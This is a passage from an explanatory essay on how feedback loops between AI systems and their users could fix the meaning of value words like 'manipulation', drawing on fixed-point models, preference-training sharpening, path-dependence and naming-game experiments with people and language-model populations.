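Hardt applies the same idea to language models that train partly on text from earlier models. Suppose each training set mixes fresh data, which follow the stable signal, with output from the latest model. Perfect training reproduces the mixture, so a round with a 10% fresh share leaves 90% of the previous error. After many rounds, the fraction of the initial error that remains is

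(1 − first fresh share) × (1 − second fresh share) × (1 − third fresh share) × …

Unless some round uses only fresh data, this product goes to zero exactly when the fresh shares add up to infinity. The error can therefore disappear even if the shares shrink, as long as they don't shrink too fast. If the shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their sum grows without limit and the error disappears. If they are 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, their sum is only 1/2, and about 58% of the initial error remains permanently.

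Keeping old data makes the error shrink more slowly. If developers never delete anything from the pool and each round add text that is 10% fresh and 90% generated, the error still goes to zero, but roughly in proportion to the number of rounds raised to the power −0.1. Halving the error then takes about a thousand times as many rounds as have already passed.

With no fresh data, a perfectly trained model reproduces its predecessor, so every starting point is a fixed point and together they form a continuum. A population that starts at 0.45 stays there, as does one that starts at 0.46, so small initial differences stay small. When the fixed points are isolated, most initial differences vanish, but a tiny difference across an unstable point grows into a large one. The trust model of Qiu and colleagues resembles a continuum once trust is high enough, because the false values on which groups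 settle aren't restricted to a short list.

These results assume that fresh data are independent of the AI. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed workers using language models. The true rate could be higher, since many cases are hard to detect and researchers with over five years' experience reported them more often (60%). Nine of the 155 respondents said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey itself.

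A ban on AI tools wouldn't fully solve this problem. A crowdworker who writes every word herself may have learned from a chatbot that tearful charity appeals are manipulative. Developers would count her answer as fresh, but part of it comes from an earlier model. If half of the 10% counted as fresh is like this, the real fresh share is 5%, and the error takes about 13.5 rounds to halve instead of 6.6. If all of it is like this, no stable signal remains and the loop again has a continuum of fixed points.

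### An AI that sharpens the majority's usage

In Hardt's linear model the AI reproduces usage faithfully. If 60% of verdicts on emotional appeals are "manipulation", the AI gives that verdict 60% of the time. Several isolated fixed points become possible if it exaggerates the majority instead. The following model is an illustration, which nobody has fitted to data. It treats all borderline appeals as alike and sets

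x′ = (1 − λ)s + λg(x), with g(x) = x³ / (x³ + (1 − x)³).

Here s is independent usage, meaning how often people would give the verdict "manipulation" if the AI had no influence, and λ is the AI's share of influence on the next round. The function g(x) is how often the AI gives that verdict when people give it with frequency x. It cubes the odds, so usage of 0.5 stays at 0.5, 0.6 becomes 0.77 and 0.8 becomes 0.98. If g(x) were equal to x, this would be Hardt's model with α = 1 − λ and β = λ.

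When s = 0.5, the midpoint is always a fixed point, because an evenly divided public gives the AI no majority to exaggerate. Near the midpoint, g has a slope of 3, so a small deviation in usage becomes three times as large in the AI's verdicts, and people then adopt a fraction λ of it. Each trip round the loop therefore multiplies the deviation by 3λ. If λ is below 1/3, deviations die out and 0.5 is the only fixed point. If λ is above 1/3, they grow until g flattens out near the extremes, which creates two new stable fixed points.

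| AI's share of influence, λ | Fixed points if s = 0.5 | Fixed points if s = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 0.4 | 0.36, 0.50 (unstable), 0.64 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 | 0.21, 0.50 (unstable), 0.79 | 0.27, 0.45 (unstable), 0.84 |
| 0.8 | 0.10, 0.50 (unstable), 0.90 | 0.12, 0.49 (unstable), 0.92 |

At λ = 0.6 and s = 0.5, a population that starts at 0.60 moves to 0.66, 0.73, 0.77, 0.78 and finally 0.79. One that starts at 0.40 follows the mirror image of this path and ends at 0.21. Both end points are quite stable, since each round shrinks a small disturbance to a fifth of its size. They are also close to 0.2 and 0.8, the values for the two imaginary countries at the start of this account of the loop, so an influence of 60% and moderate sharpening would be enough to produce that outcome.

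This example has several fixed points even though its influence strength is only 0.6, well below Hardt's 0.9. The contraction condition applies to the whole loop, from usage through the AI's interpretation and back to usage. A faithful AI multiplies differences in usage by 1 in the first step, so only the influence strength β matters. A sharpening AI multiplies them by up to 3, so the whole loop can multiply them by 3 × 0.6 = 1.8, which is above the contraction limit of 1.

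When independent usage leans one way, the loop is more likely to settle on that side, but it can still have a fixed point on the other. With s = 0.6 and λ = 0.6, it can settle at 0.27, less than half of what people would say without the AI. A population that starts at its own independent usage of 0.6 goes to 0.84, and only a start below about 0.45 leads to 0.27. Something would first have to push usage that low, such as an early AI that treated most emotional appeals as harmless. The lean also raises the influence needed for several fixed points from 1/3 to about 0.53. At λ = 0.6, the loop has only one fixed point if s is above about 0.67 or below about 0.33. A public that mostly agrees about emotional appeals is therefore protected against ending up on the other side in a way that a divided public isn't.

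Even a single fixed point can be far from independent usage. With s = 0.6 and λ = 0.4, the loop always ends at 0.74, while the linear model would end at 0.6.

It is also debatable whether the AI's interpretation is correct at these fixed points. At 0.79, the AI calls about 98% of borderline appeals manipulation, while people call 79% of them manipulation. The AI is right about almost every case if a word covers whatever most people apply it to, but if an accurate interpretation has to reflect how divided people are, the AI is overconfident, even though it has no pressure to change.

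### Whether AI systems do sharpen

Preference training, which rewards a model for answers that human raters prefer, is a reason to expect sharpening. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) analysed the standard method, which includes a penalty for departing from an earlier reference model. If a share p of raters prefers one of two answers, a fully trained model gives that answer with probability proportional to p raised to the power of 1 divided by the penalty's weight. When the reference model favours neither answer, this formula is the function g with that power in place of the 3.

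The cube corresponds to a penalty of 1/3. Developers typically use 0.01 to 0.1, which gives powers of 10 to 100. At a power of 10, an answer that 80% of raters prefer appears 99.9999% of the time. When s = 0.5, several fixed points appear once λ exceeds 1 divided by the power, so an AI would need more than a tenth of the influence on usage at a power of 10, and more than a hundredth at 100. The formula describes an ideal endpoint that actual training may not reach, and a reference model that already gives one answer far more often could outweigh a narrow majority for another.

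Developers often want sharpening. In one popular set of ratings that Slocum and colleagues used, raters disagreed 37% of the time, and researchers attribute much of this to random error, so following the majority removes mistakes. But if usage settles what "manipulation" covers, people who disagree about the man and his cancer screening aren't making random errors, and a model that treats the minority as noise discards part of the usage it was supposed to follow.

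Experiments show that sharpening depends on how the model is asked. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o to answer A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%. It answered A in all 200 separate calls, and switched to B when they reversed the percentages. But when they asked it to describe the distribution in a single call, it correctly gave 70% and 30%.

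The same contrast appeared with real survey questions. When GPT-4o played a respondent with a given background 50 times, it gave an identical answer every time in 57% of cases. Its direct estimate of the public's answers was about twice as close to the actual survey as its combined role-played answers were. One family of open models, whose training stages are all public, got worse at reproducing a stated distribution at every stage after the initial training on text. GPT-4o is an old model, but several other model families also failed at the simpler task of picking a random number.

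A designer therefore has some control over which model of the loop applies. An AI that estimates what share of people would call an appeal manipulation, and acts on that estimate, could be close to the linear case. An AI that judges whether each appeal is manipulation may behave like GPT-4o and always side with the majority. In that extreme case, with s = 0.5 and λ = 0.6, the stable points are exactly 0.2 and 0.8.

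*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that, on some datasets, some models produce more varied output than the people they imitate. Such a model would pull a divided population towards an even split, leaving the loop with one fixed point.

### What changes as people rely more on AI

In the sharpening model with s = 0.5, one outcome splits into two as λ gradually rises past 1/3. Other models of growing reliance on AI also have thresholds, but a threshold doesn't always mean several outcomes.

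Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*, model the links between people's cognitive ability, data quality and AI capability. All three grow when people rely little on AI for their thinking, settle at moderate reliance with outside help, and decline or stagnate at high reliance. For any fixed level of reliance above zero, the equations are linear and have one fixed point, which is stable whenever the coefficients are positive. The outcome can therefore change a great deal as reliance grows, but it doesn't depend on history, so two societies with the same reliance would end up in the same place. Wu and colleagues present the model as conceptual and don't fit it to data.

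*Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which two stable outcomes can coexist. People choose between working alone and working with AI, and they copy whoever seems to do better. Those who use AI lose skill, which makes working alone less attractive. But AI-assisted work becomes less original as more people produce it, which makes AI less attractive. If skill loss outweighs this crowding by enough, a society with little AI use and high skill and a society with heavy AI use and low skill can both be stable under the same conditions.

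In the paper's main example, this happens whenever the basic benefit of AI lies between about 0.325 and 0.925, where 1 is what a fully skilled person gets from working alone. The example is about skill rather than the meaning of words, but it has the same structure as the sharpening model, in that history matters only when a reinforcing effect is stronger than a correcting one.

### Observations that would separate the models

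The linear and sharpening models make opposite predictions about whether two groups that start on either side of an even split will converge. Take s = 0.5, an AI influence of 0.6, and two similar groups that start at 0.45 and 0.55. With a faithful AI, they move to 0.47 and 0.53 after one round, narrowing the gap from 0.10 to 0.06. With an AI that cubes the odds, they move to about 0.41 and 0.59, widening the gap to nearly 0.18. If there were a continuum of fixed points, the gap would stay at 0.10.

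To test whether the loop has several fixed points, researchers would have to create the starting difference themselves, for instance by giving randomly chosen groups AIs with different initial interpretations. Two real countries that keep using a word differently may have usage that would differ even without the AI's influence, or they may be converging too slowly for anyone to notice. Habit slows convergence further. If most of this year's usage carries over from last year's whatever the AI does, each round moves the population only part of the way, but the fixed points don't change.

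Researchers could also measure the response curve and count how many times it crosses the diagonal. They would show an AI bodies of usage in which 30%, 50% or 70% of verdicts are "manipulation" and record its own verdicts, then measure how far people's usage follows an AI that leans each way. A curved response does not prove that there are several fixed points. Hardt gives examples in which people respond along an S-shaped curve but retraining still follows the linear rule, because the AI's training corrects for the curve. Neither the contraction argument nor the pencil argument covers jumps in the curve. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that jumps are common wherever someone turns a prediction into a yes-or-no decision, and that they can leave a loop with no stable point.

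The method already works for groups made up only of AI agents. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) told each agent what the others in its group thought about a question with two possible answers, and asked it to choose one. They tested nine language models on 100 pairs of opinions. In nearly all cases, the chance of choosing an answer followed an S-shaped curve with two parameters, the strength of conformity and the model's own bias. A group should have two stable states when conformity is strong and bias is weak, but only one when bias is strong enough.

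They then simulated groups in which nearly everyone began with the opinion the model was biased against. The measured curves correctly distinguished the opinion pairs for which this majority lasted from those for which it dissolved. Groups of 50 copies of the model Gemma 3 27B always came to favour renewable energy over fossil fuels, but they could settle on either side of a question about gender self-identification and biological sex. Groups of a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, had only one outcome on that question. The number of fixed points thus depended on the model as well as the topic, so "manipulation" might settle on only one meaning with one AI but on either of two with another. The simulated agents had no memory and no human users. For a value word, researchers would also have to measure the human half of the curve, which nobody has done.

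## How starting conditions and the order of deployment decide the outcome

The philosopher Mark Wilson, in *Predicate Meets Property* (1982), imagined an isolated people, the Druids, whose word for an aeroplane depends on how they first encounter one. *Do Semantics Properties Involve the Future?* retells a version in which a Druid who sees a plane fly over calls it by his word for birds. If he instead finds the plane after it has crashed, he takes it from a distance for a newly built house, then decides that houses needn't be made of wood.

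Jackman (1999), in *We Live Forwards but Understand Backwards*, reduced the example to a single word. On his Druids' island, birds are the only things that fly. A Druid called Edwin calls them "aves" and believes both that only aves can fly and that all aves are alive. If he first sees a plane in the sky, he calls it an ave, and when it lands he gives up the belief that all aves are alive. If he first sees one on the ground, he says it isn't an ave, and when it takes off he gives up the belief that only aves can fly. "Ave" ends up meaning "flying thing" in the first case and "bird" in the second, and in both Edwin thinks he has meant the same thing all along.

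People may be in Edwin's position with "manipulation". Suppose they believe that manipulators want something for themselves and work on feelings instead of giving reasons. These two beliefs mostly lead to the same judgments about salesmen, but they lead to different judgments about an AI that has nothing to gain and asks a man to imagine telling his daughter about his missed screening. Someone who first hears such a remark from a hospital's assistant might drop the second belief, while someone who first hears one from a companion app that makes users feel guilty for saying goodbye might drop the first. Jackman (2020), in *Construction and continuity*, considers such conflicts common in disputed philosophical concepts. For instance, people may believe that knowledge requires certainty and still say that they know things they aren't certain of.

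The order in which AI systems are deployed can't give a word just any meaning. Jackman calls a consistent way of using a word accessible if it keeps enough of people's firmly held beliefs and applications, and no rival keeps significantly more. By 1750, he suggests, "gold" may have had only one accessible meaning left. Similarly, no sequence of AI systems is likely to persuade people that reading out a train timetable is manipulation. First encounters matter when past usage doesn't settle whether a word applies, a situation that the philosopher Friedrich Waismann called open texture. Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, give the example of "mother", which nobody had to choose a meaning for until one woman could produce the egg, another carry the child and a third raise it. They point out that speakers in such cases can also use the word in two senses or coin new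 words, instead of choosing one meaning.

Something similar may have happened to a real word. Around 1820 naturalists gave the name "Grant's zebra" to a zebra from Kenya, and a few years later they named a different-looking one from what is now Zimbabwe "Chapman's zebra". They later discovered that the two interbreed near the Zambezi and shade into each other. Jackman argues that if they had explored the Zambezi first, "Grant's zebra" would probably have come to cover the whole species. This is plausible, but it can't be tested.

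Philosophers disagree about whether these later events change a word's meaning or settle what it already meant. Jackman holds that they can settle it, a view known as temporal externalism. Wilson thought that what a word covers at a given time should depend on how people use it at that time. *Do Semantics Properties Involve the Future?* objects that Edwin would need a standing belief about aves that allows for events he can't foresee. The dispute doesn't affect predictions of where usage will end up, but it matters for judging an early AI. On Jackman's view, an AI that treated most emotional appeals as harmless in its first year could have been right at the time because of how people came to talk ten years later. He makes an exception for communities that split. If one country settled at 0.2 and the other at 0.8, neither could claim to know what their common ancestors had meant.

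### First movers and last movers

The Pólya urn is the simplest mathematical model in which early events count for more than later ones. The urn starts with one red and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats. The first draw moves the share of red balls from 1/2 to either 2/3 or 1/3. If the urn is evenly divided when it holds 100 balls, the next draw moves the share by only about half a percentage point. The share always converges to a fixed value, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

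An urn that starts with 50 balls of each colour is much more predictable than one that starts with two balls. The first draw changes each colour's share by only about half a percentage point, and about 95% of runs end with a share between 0.4 and 0.6. If each ball stands for a verdict that later speakers may copy, the meaning of a word with a long record of verdicts is hard to change. "Manipulation" has a long record for salesmen and jealous husbands but hardly any for truthful emotional appeals by machines, so those appeals may be closer to the two-ball urn.

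The economist W. Brian Arthur studied a related process in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), in which every new buyer eventually chooses the same technology. Two kinds of buyer arrive in random order, and each kind naturally prefers a different technology. But a technology also becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. Suppose a buyer's natural preference is worth 10 points and each earlier adopter adds 1. Once either technology leads by 11 adopters, even buyers who naturally prefer the other choose it, so its lead can only grow. Until then, each buyer moves the lead up or down by 1 at random, so lock-in takes 121 buyers on average.

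If AI companies had to adopt a standard test for manipulation, some would prefer a strict test and others a lenient one, but each would also gain from using the same test as the rest, because customers and regulators could then compare scores. A few early adopters might determine which test everyone uses. Economists have disputed how often this happens. Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) argued in *The Fable of the Keys* that the evidence was weak for the most famous supposed example, the survival of the QWERTY keyboard against a better rival.

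A billion users would average out the luck and make the outcome predictable only if each of them drew separately from a full urn. If one model gives the first million people who ask the same verdict on the same appeal, the process is more like drawing once and then adding a million balls of the color drawn.

The system deployed last can also have the advantage. Let x be the share of borderline emotional appeals that people consider manipulation, and suppose it starts at 0.5. System A warns people about emotional appeals and moves x halfway to 1. System B makes such appeals freely and moves x halfway to 0. If A comes first, x rises to 0.75 and then falls to 0.375. If B comes first, x falls to 0.25 and then rises to 0.625. The systems and the public are the same in both cases, but x ends 0.25 higher when A comes last, whatever its starting value.

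The outcome depends on which AI people use next. With a faithful AI and an even split in independent usage, both populations drift back to 0.5, so the order has no lasting effect. With the sharpening AI described earlier, at 60% influence, the first population goes to 0.21 and the second to 0.79.

Whether the first or the last mover wins can depend on how much time passes between them. Let A and B be weaker, so that each moves usage only a quarter of the way, and let the sharpening loop run either straight after both or for one round in between as well:

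| Order | Share after both systems | Where the loop settles |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B at once | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| A, one round of the loop, then B | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| B, then A at once | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| B, one round of the loop, then A | 0.48 | 0.21 |

In the first row, B wins because it is deployed last. In the second row, A raises usage to 0.625, the loop raises it further to 0.69, and B can no longer bring it below 0.5. A single round is enough to shift the advantage from the last mover to the first. These numbers are illustrative, and real gaps between deployments might be too short or too long to matter. Still, they suggest that a company that releases its model a month after a rival's could be in a very different position from one that releases it after the public has been talking to the rival's model for two years.

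### A slight preference among a few hundred raters

The people who rate a model's answers during training influence it before the public does. Their preferences may be one reason why language models overuse words such as "underscore" and "nuanced". In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) investigated this by comparing two versions of Meta's small Llama 3.2 model, one from before and one from after training on human preferences. They had both versions continue the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the earlier version's text and 51.4 times in the later version's. The later version used 814 words significantly more often than the earlier one, and 813 of those more often than the human authors had.

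The two versions differ in other ways too, so Juzek and Ward tested whether people prefer the suspect words. They generated thousands of abstracts and picked 30 pairs of similar length and content, in which one abstract contained many of the suspect words and the other few. Since AI companies often hire raters in poorer countries, they recruited 400 people from countries such as Nigeria and the Philippines, 90% of them in Africa. After excluding careless and very fast answers, they had 4,039 ratings. Raters preferred the abstract with more of the suspect words 52.4% of the time.

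Training can enlarge a small preference. Under the formula of Slocum and colleagues, with a power of 10 and a reference model that favours neither answer, a 52.4% preference for one answer becomes a 72% chance that the model gives it. With a power of 100, the chance is more than 99.9%. A preference too slight for any rater to notice could therefore affect the answers that every user gets.

The result for "nuanced" doesn't fit this account. The word showed the largest increase of any, yet abstracts containing it won only 46.6% of the time, while abstracts with the suspect words in the other pairs won 54.5%. Juzek and Ward suggest that people may have noticed the word and reacted against it, as they had seen with "delve" in an earlier study, but say this needs more data. They also can't rule out that the winning abstracts differed in sentence structure or style.

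It is also unclear whose preference the model learned. The raters may have liked these words because of their own youth or the English they speak. They may also have been skimming unfamiliar science and treating fancy words as a sign of quality, in which case the model learned a habit that the raters might not show in their own writing. The study measured how often words appear, and nobody has shown the same effect for which cases a value word covers. But if a few hundred people had to judge in an afternoon which emotional appeals are manipulative, their verdicts would be among the early ones that influence how the word is applied later.

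### Histories that researchers ran more than once

Nobody can tell from a single history whether the winner was lucky or inevitable, so Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, ran eight histories at once. On a website, 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others each belonged to one of eight separate "worlds", where they could also see how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. All the counts started at zero.

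The researchers measured each song's appeal by the choices of people who saw no download counts. In the worlds with counts, the popular songs became more popular and the unpopular ones less so, and which songs were popular varied from world to world. Both effects were stronger when the website listed the songs in order of downloads instead of scattering them over a grid. One song, "Lockdown" by 52metro, ranked 26th in appeal but came first in one world and 40th in another.

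Luck mattered less for the best songs, which rarely did badly, and for the worst, which rarely did well. In a follow-up, *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts showed 12,207 people a ranking they had secretly inverted. Most songs then became about as popular or unpopular as the false ranking implied, but the very best ones recovered in the long run. If the same pattern holds for value words, order should matter most for appeals that divide people and least for those on which people already lean heavily one way.

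*Opinion Cascades and the Unpredictability of Partisan Polarization* (Macy, Deri and colleagues, 2019) applied the same method to political opinions, which are closer to value words than songs are. More than 4,500 Democrats and Republicans gave their views on issues that neither party had yet taken up, such as whether to use AI software to catch online blackmailers. The researchers divided them into parallel groups. In most groups, people could see which party's supporters had so far been more likely to agree with a statement. In the rest, they answered without this information.

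Democrats and Republicans differed more when people could see how others had answered, and the party that supported an issue in one group could oppose it in another. A person who knew only one of these groups could easily have made the mistake of attributing its result to each party's deep values.

The same could happen with AI and "manipulation". If an early, widely reported dispute happened to turn one party against emotional appeals by chatbots, its supporters might adopt a strict standard for what counts as manipulation and its opponents a lenient one. But the participants in this experiment gave quick opinions on unfamiliar issues with nothing at stake, and the researchers did not test whether those opinions lasted a month. The participants also had a reason to disagree with the other party, which people don't usually have when they settle what a word covers.

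Both experiments compared groups that couldn't see each other. If one model serves a billion people, they are all in one group. An accident in the model's first months might then have as much influence as in any of the eight song markets, but there would be no separate group in which to observe a different outcome, such as "Lockdown" coming 40th.

### Why large groups may settle on the same categories

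Many models of how people invent categories together use the Category Game, described in *Cultural Evolution of Categorization* (Contreras Kallens, Dale and Smaldino, 2018). A speaker sees two or more colours and names one of them, and a hearer has to guess which one she means. If he guesses right, both forget every other name they had for that range of colours. If he guesses wrong, he adds her word to his list. After many such meetings between random pairs, a simulated population usually agrees on a set of names and on roughly where each colour ends. The rules don't require a second population to draw the boundaries in the same places.

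Guilbeault, Baronchelli and Centola (2021), in *Experimental Evidence for Scale-Induced Category Convergence Across Populations*, played a similar game with people. They divided 1,480 participants into groups of 2 to 50, repeatedly paired members within each group, and showed them vague shapes that had no names. Speakers offered names such as "bunny" and "crab". The small groups ended with very different sets of categories from one another. The groups of 50 ended with similar sets, even though they came up with far more names along the way.

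Sampling explains much of this. Suppose 60% of people would naturally call a shape a bunny and 40% a crab, and each group adopts whichever name most of its members think of first. "Bunny" then wins in 65% of groups of three, about 93% of groups of 51, and practically all groups of a thousand. Large groups agree with each other because each contains a good sample of the same population. The real process was more complicated because people had to hear a name often enough before they adopted it, but a name that occurred to more people was more likely to be heard that often in a large group.

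This seems to contradict the song experiment, where the worlds diverged even though each had hundreds of visitors. One likely reason is that every visitor to a world saw the same running total of downloads, so a few early downloads could affect everyone who came later. In the naming game, people met one partner at a time, so many names could spread in different parts of the group before one took over. This explanation is a guess, because the two tasks also differ in other ways.

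The number of users may matter less than the number of independent proposals. An AI that collects verdicts on emotional appeals from a million people who haven't heard its own view would be like a very large group, and a rerun of history would probably give the same result. An AI that tells a million people its view first would be like a group of one, in which "crab", a label from Guilbeault and colleagues' experiment, would win 40% of the time. If the public is evenly divided, even a large group's result could change from one rerun to the next, because there is no majority for a sample to find. All the groups in the experiment came from the same online labour market, so we can't conclude from it that people from different cultures would converge.

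### Chains of learners that forget their starting point

A second body of work suggests that starting conditions may eventually have no effect. In iterated learning, one person learns from examples that another person produced and then produces examples for the next, as children learn a language from adults who learned it the same way. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning with Bayesian Agents*, analyzed where such a chain ends up. Each learner starts with a prior, which is how plausible she finds each possible meaning before she has heard any examples. She updates it by Bayes' rule when she hears examples, then picks a meaning at random, with probability equal to its updated plausibility.

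They proved that, after enough learners, the probability of finding a given meaning in use equals its prior probability, provided that all learners share the same prior and any meaning can eventually give way to any other. The core of the proof is short. Suppose the teacher's meaning h already follows the prior. Then the examples d that she produces follow exactly the distribution P(d) that the learner expects, and the probability that the learner picks h is

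sum over all d of P(h given d) × P(d) = P(h).

The prior therefore reproduces itself, and any other starting distribution moves towards it.

Suppose "manipulation" has a narrow meaning, which excludes most truthful emotional appeals, and a broad one, which includes them. Learners give the narrow meaning a prior probability of 70%. Each hears a single verdict from the previous speaker, which matches that speaker's own meaning 90% of the time. If the first speaker uses the broad meaning, the first learner has a 28% chance of using the narrow one, the fifth 65% and the tenth 70%. If the first speaker uses the narrow meaning, the chance falls from 100% to the same 70%.

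In *Iterated Learning*, Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky (2007) found a comparable pattern in people. Each participant learned how the length of one bar depended on the length of another, and their answers became the next person's training examples. Some chains of learners started from a rising line and others from a falling line, a curve or random points. Within nine learners, nearly all the chains had arrived at a rising line.

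The starting point matters for longer when each learner copies more accurately. If verdicts match the speaker's meaning 90% of the time, the effect of the starting point halves in fewer than two learners. If they match 99% of the time, it takes about 14. The result also depends on how learners choose between meanings. Griffiths and Kalish showed that if learners always pick the most plausible meaning, the chain need not reflect the prior. In this example, they would adopt whichever meaning matched the verdict they heard, and each meaning would be in use half of the time despite the 70% prior.

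An AI in the chain has its own prior, which comes from its training. If every second learner were an AI that gave the narrow meaning a prior of only 20%, people would use that meaning 49% of the time in the long run instead of 70%. History still wouldn't affect that long-run share, but the AI's prior would, however many people joined the chain.

The more serious difficulty is that an AI serving a billion people learns from many teachers, not one. Kenny Smith (2009), in *Iterated Learning in Populations of Bayesian Agents*, found that the simple link between prior and outcome no longer holds when learners hear from several people. To see why in the same example, suppose the 70% prior and 90% accuracy stay the same, but each learner hears five verdicts from five random members of a large population and assumes that all five speakers mean the same thing. If fewer than about 36% of the population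 use the narrow meaning at the start, its share falls to about 5% and stays there, but if more do, it rises to about 99%. Because learners assume that everyone means the same thing, they side with the majority they hear, much as a sharpening AI does, so the starting point again decides the outcome. A learner who allowed that people might mean different things by the word would not make this mistake.

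## How small disturbances and committed minorities move a settled meaning

After a population settles on a meaning for "manipulation", it will still face scandals, court cases and campaigns. Whether one of these changes the meaning permanently depends on how far it moves usage and how close the nearest basin boundary is. In the sharpening loop described earlier, the AI has 60% of the influence, and people would call 60% of borderline emotional appeals manipulation without the AI's influence. The loop has stable fixed points at 0.27 and 0.84, and the unstable one at 0.45 is the boundary between their basins. Usage must rise by about 0.18 to leave the lower basin, or fall by about 0.39 to leave the upper one.

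A single push that falls short of the boundary has no lasting effect. If a scandal lifts usage from 0.27 to 0.37, the loop brings it back to 0.34, 0.31 and 0.29 over the next three rounds. Near the boundary, a much smaller push is enough to change the outcome. A population at 0.44 would fall to 0.27 on its own, but a push of 0.02 would send it up to 0.84.

Small pushes can also add up if they come faster than the loop undoes them. Starting from 0.27, usage crosses the boundary after three pushes of 0.10 in consecutive rounds, but not after two. If ten rounds pass between pushes, no number of them is enough. With a push of 0.02 in every round, usage stalls at about 0.31, while a push of 0.04 in every round takes it over the boundary in the eleventh round. Dislodging usage from the upper fixed point again takes more, a steady downward push of about 0.11 a round. A consumer group that campaigns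 every year might therefore shift a settled meaning that one large scandal could not.

### Rare mistakes over a very long time

Economists have worked out what happens when the disturbances are random mistakes that never stop completely. Foster and Young (1990) introduced the idea of stochastic stability in *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics*. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) defines an equilibrium as stochastically stable if the population still spends a positive share of its time there as the error rate shrinks to zero. Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993) and Young (1993) used random mistakes to explain which convention a population ends up with.

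Suppose a group of ten people has two conventions. It leaves the first if at least two people make a mistake in the same round, and the second only if at least four do. These thresholds roughly match pushes of 0.18 and 0.39. If each person errs 1% of the time, two or more err together about once in 230 rounds, and four or more about once in 500,000. The group therefore spends more than 99.9% of its time at the second convention. If mistakes are rarer, the group moves less often but spends an even larger share of its time at the second convention, because the chance of four simultaneous mistakes falls much faster than the chance of two.

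Starting conditions then have no effect in the long run. A group that starts at the first convention will eventually leave it and spend nearly all its time at the second, just like a group that started there. With more than two conventions the calculation is harder, since a group may move from one to another through a third, but the starting point still doesn't affect the long-run result.

However, the long run can be extremely long. In a group of 100 with the same proportions, 18 people would have to err at once before the group left even the weaker convention. At an error rate of 1%, that happens about once in 70 million billion rounds. Trivedi and colleagues point out that the wait grows exponentially with population size for some kinds of adaptation, and that the population may stay at a harmful equilibrium in the meantime. In a country of millions, the starting point decides which convention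 people live with, even though the theory is right about which one would eventually win.

The wait is this long only if people err independently and anyone can meet anyone. *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* (Ellison, 1993) shows that it can be far shorter when people deal mainly with a few neighbours, because a small cluster can switch and the change can spread from there. AI may also make people's errors less independent, since one faulty model update could give millions of people the same odd verdict at once.

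Trivedi and colleagues argue more generally that introducing a powerful AI system into a society can move it from one basin to another, and that timing, scale and even interface design may determine which one it ends up in. They define the equilibrium selection risk of a deployment as the welfare of the equilibrium that society leaves minus the welfare of the one it enters. The risk can be positive even if the AI does nothing misaligned, because the damage comes from how others respond. The definition requires a way to rank the equilibria, which is much easier for traffic jams than for the meanings of a value word.

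### The naming game with people and with language models

Researchers who study how conventions form and collapse often use the naming game, in which players try to agree on a name for one object. In its simplest version:

1. Every player starts with an empty list of names.
2. The game picks two players at random. One, the speaker, says a random name from her list, or invents one if the list is empty.
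3. If the hearer has that name on his list, both players delete all their other names. If he doesn't, he adds it.
4. The game picks another pair, and so on.

Names multiply at first, then spread, until one has displaced the rest. No player sees how popular a name is overall or tries to bring the whole group into agreement.

Centola and Baronchelli (2015), in *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions*, had people play a variant in which both partners named a pictured face at the same time. A match earned each of them 50 cents and a mismatch cost them 25. In groups of 24, 48 and 96 where anyone could meet anyone, a shared name always emerged. When each person could meet only four fixed neighbours, local names kept each other from spreading, and after 25 rounds the most popular one had reached only about a third of the group.

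Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, replaced the people with copies of a language model. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Llama, all now old, with 24 copies of a single model in each population. Each copy saw a record of its last five interactions and chose one of ten letters, gaining 100 points for a match and losing 50 for a mismatch. The instructions didn't mention that it belonged to a population. Every population settled on one letter, within about 15 rounds for all models except Llama 2. Larger populations, of up to 200 copies, also settled on one letter.

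Some letters won far more often than others, even when the copies had no initial preference. With no history, Llama 3.1 chose M over Q in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, which is consistent with an even split. By the third interaction, it chose M 56.3% of the time. The bias came from how the model responded to its history. A copy that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 85% of the time. After the same history with the letters swapped, a copy chose Q only 45% of the time. An AI could similarly give balanced verdicts when developers test it on single emotional appeals, yet come to favour one meaning of "manipulation" as it talks with people who disagree.

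The researchers then tried to overturn settled conventions by adding committed agents, which always gave the other letter. The share needed, called the critical mass, ranged from 2% to 67%, a large majority, depending on the model and the letter. In a population of 48 copies of Llama 3, one committed agent, or 2%, was enough. Llama 3.1 populations that had settled on the weaker letter abandoned it without any committed agents. The letter that won more often from a fresh start was also harder to overturn, which Flint Ashery and colleagues explain by its larger and deeper basin of attraction. The basins of the fixed points at 0.27 and 0.84 also differ in size and depth.

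### Whether the models were recalling the experiment

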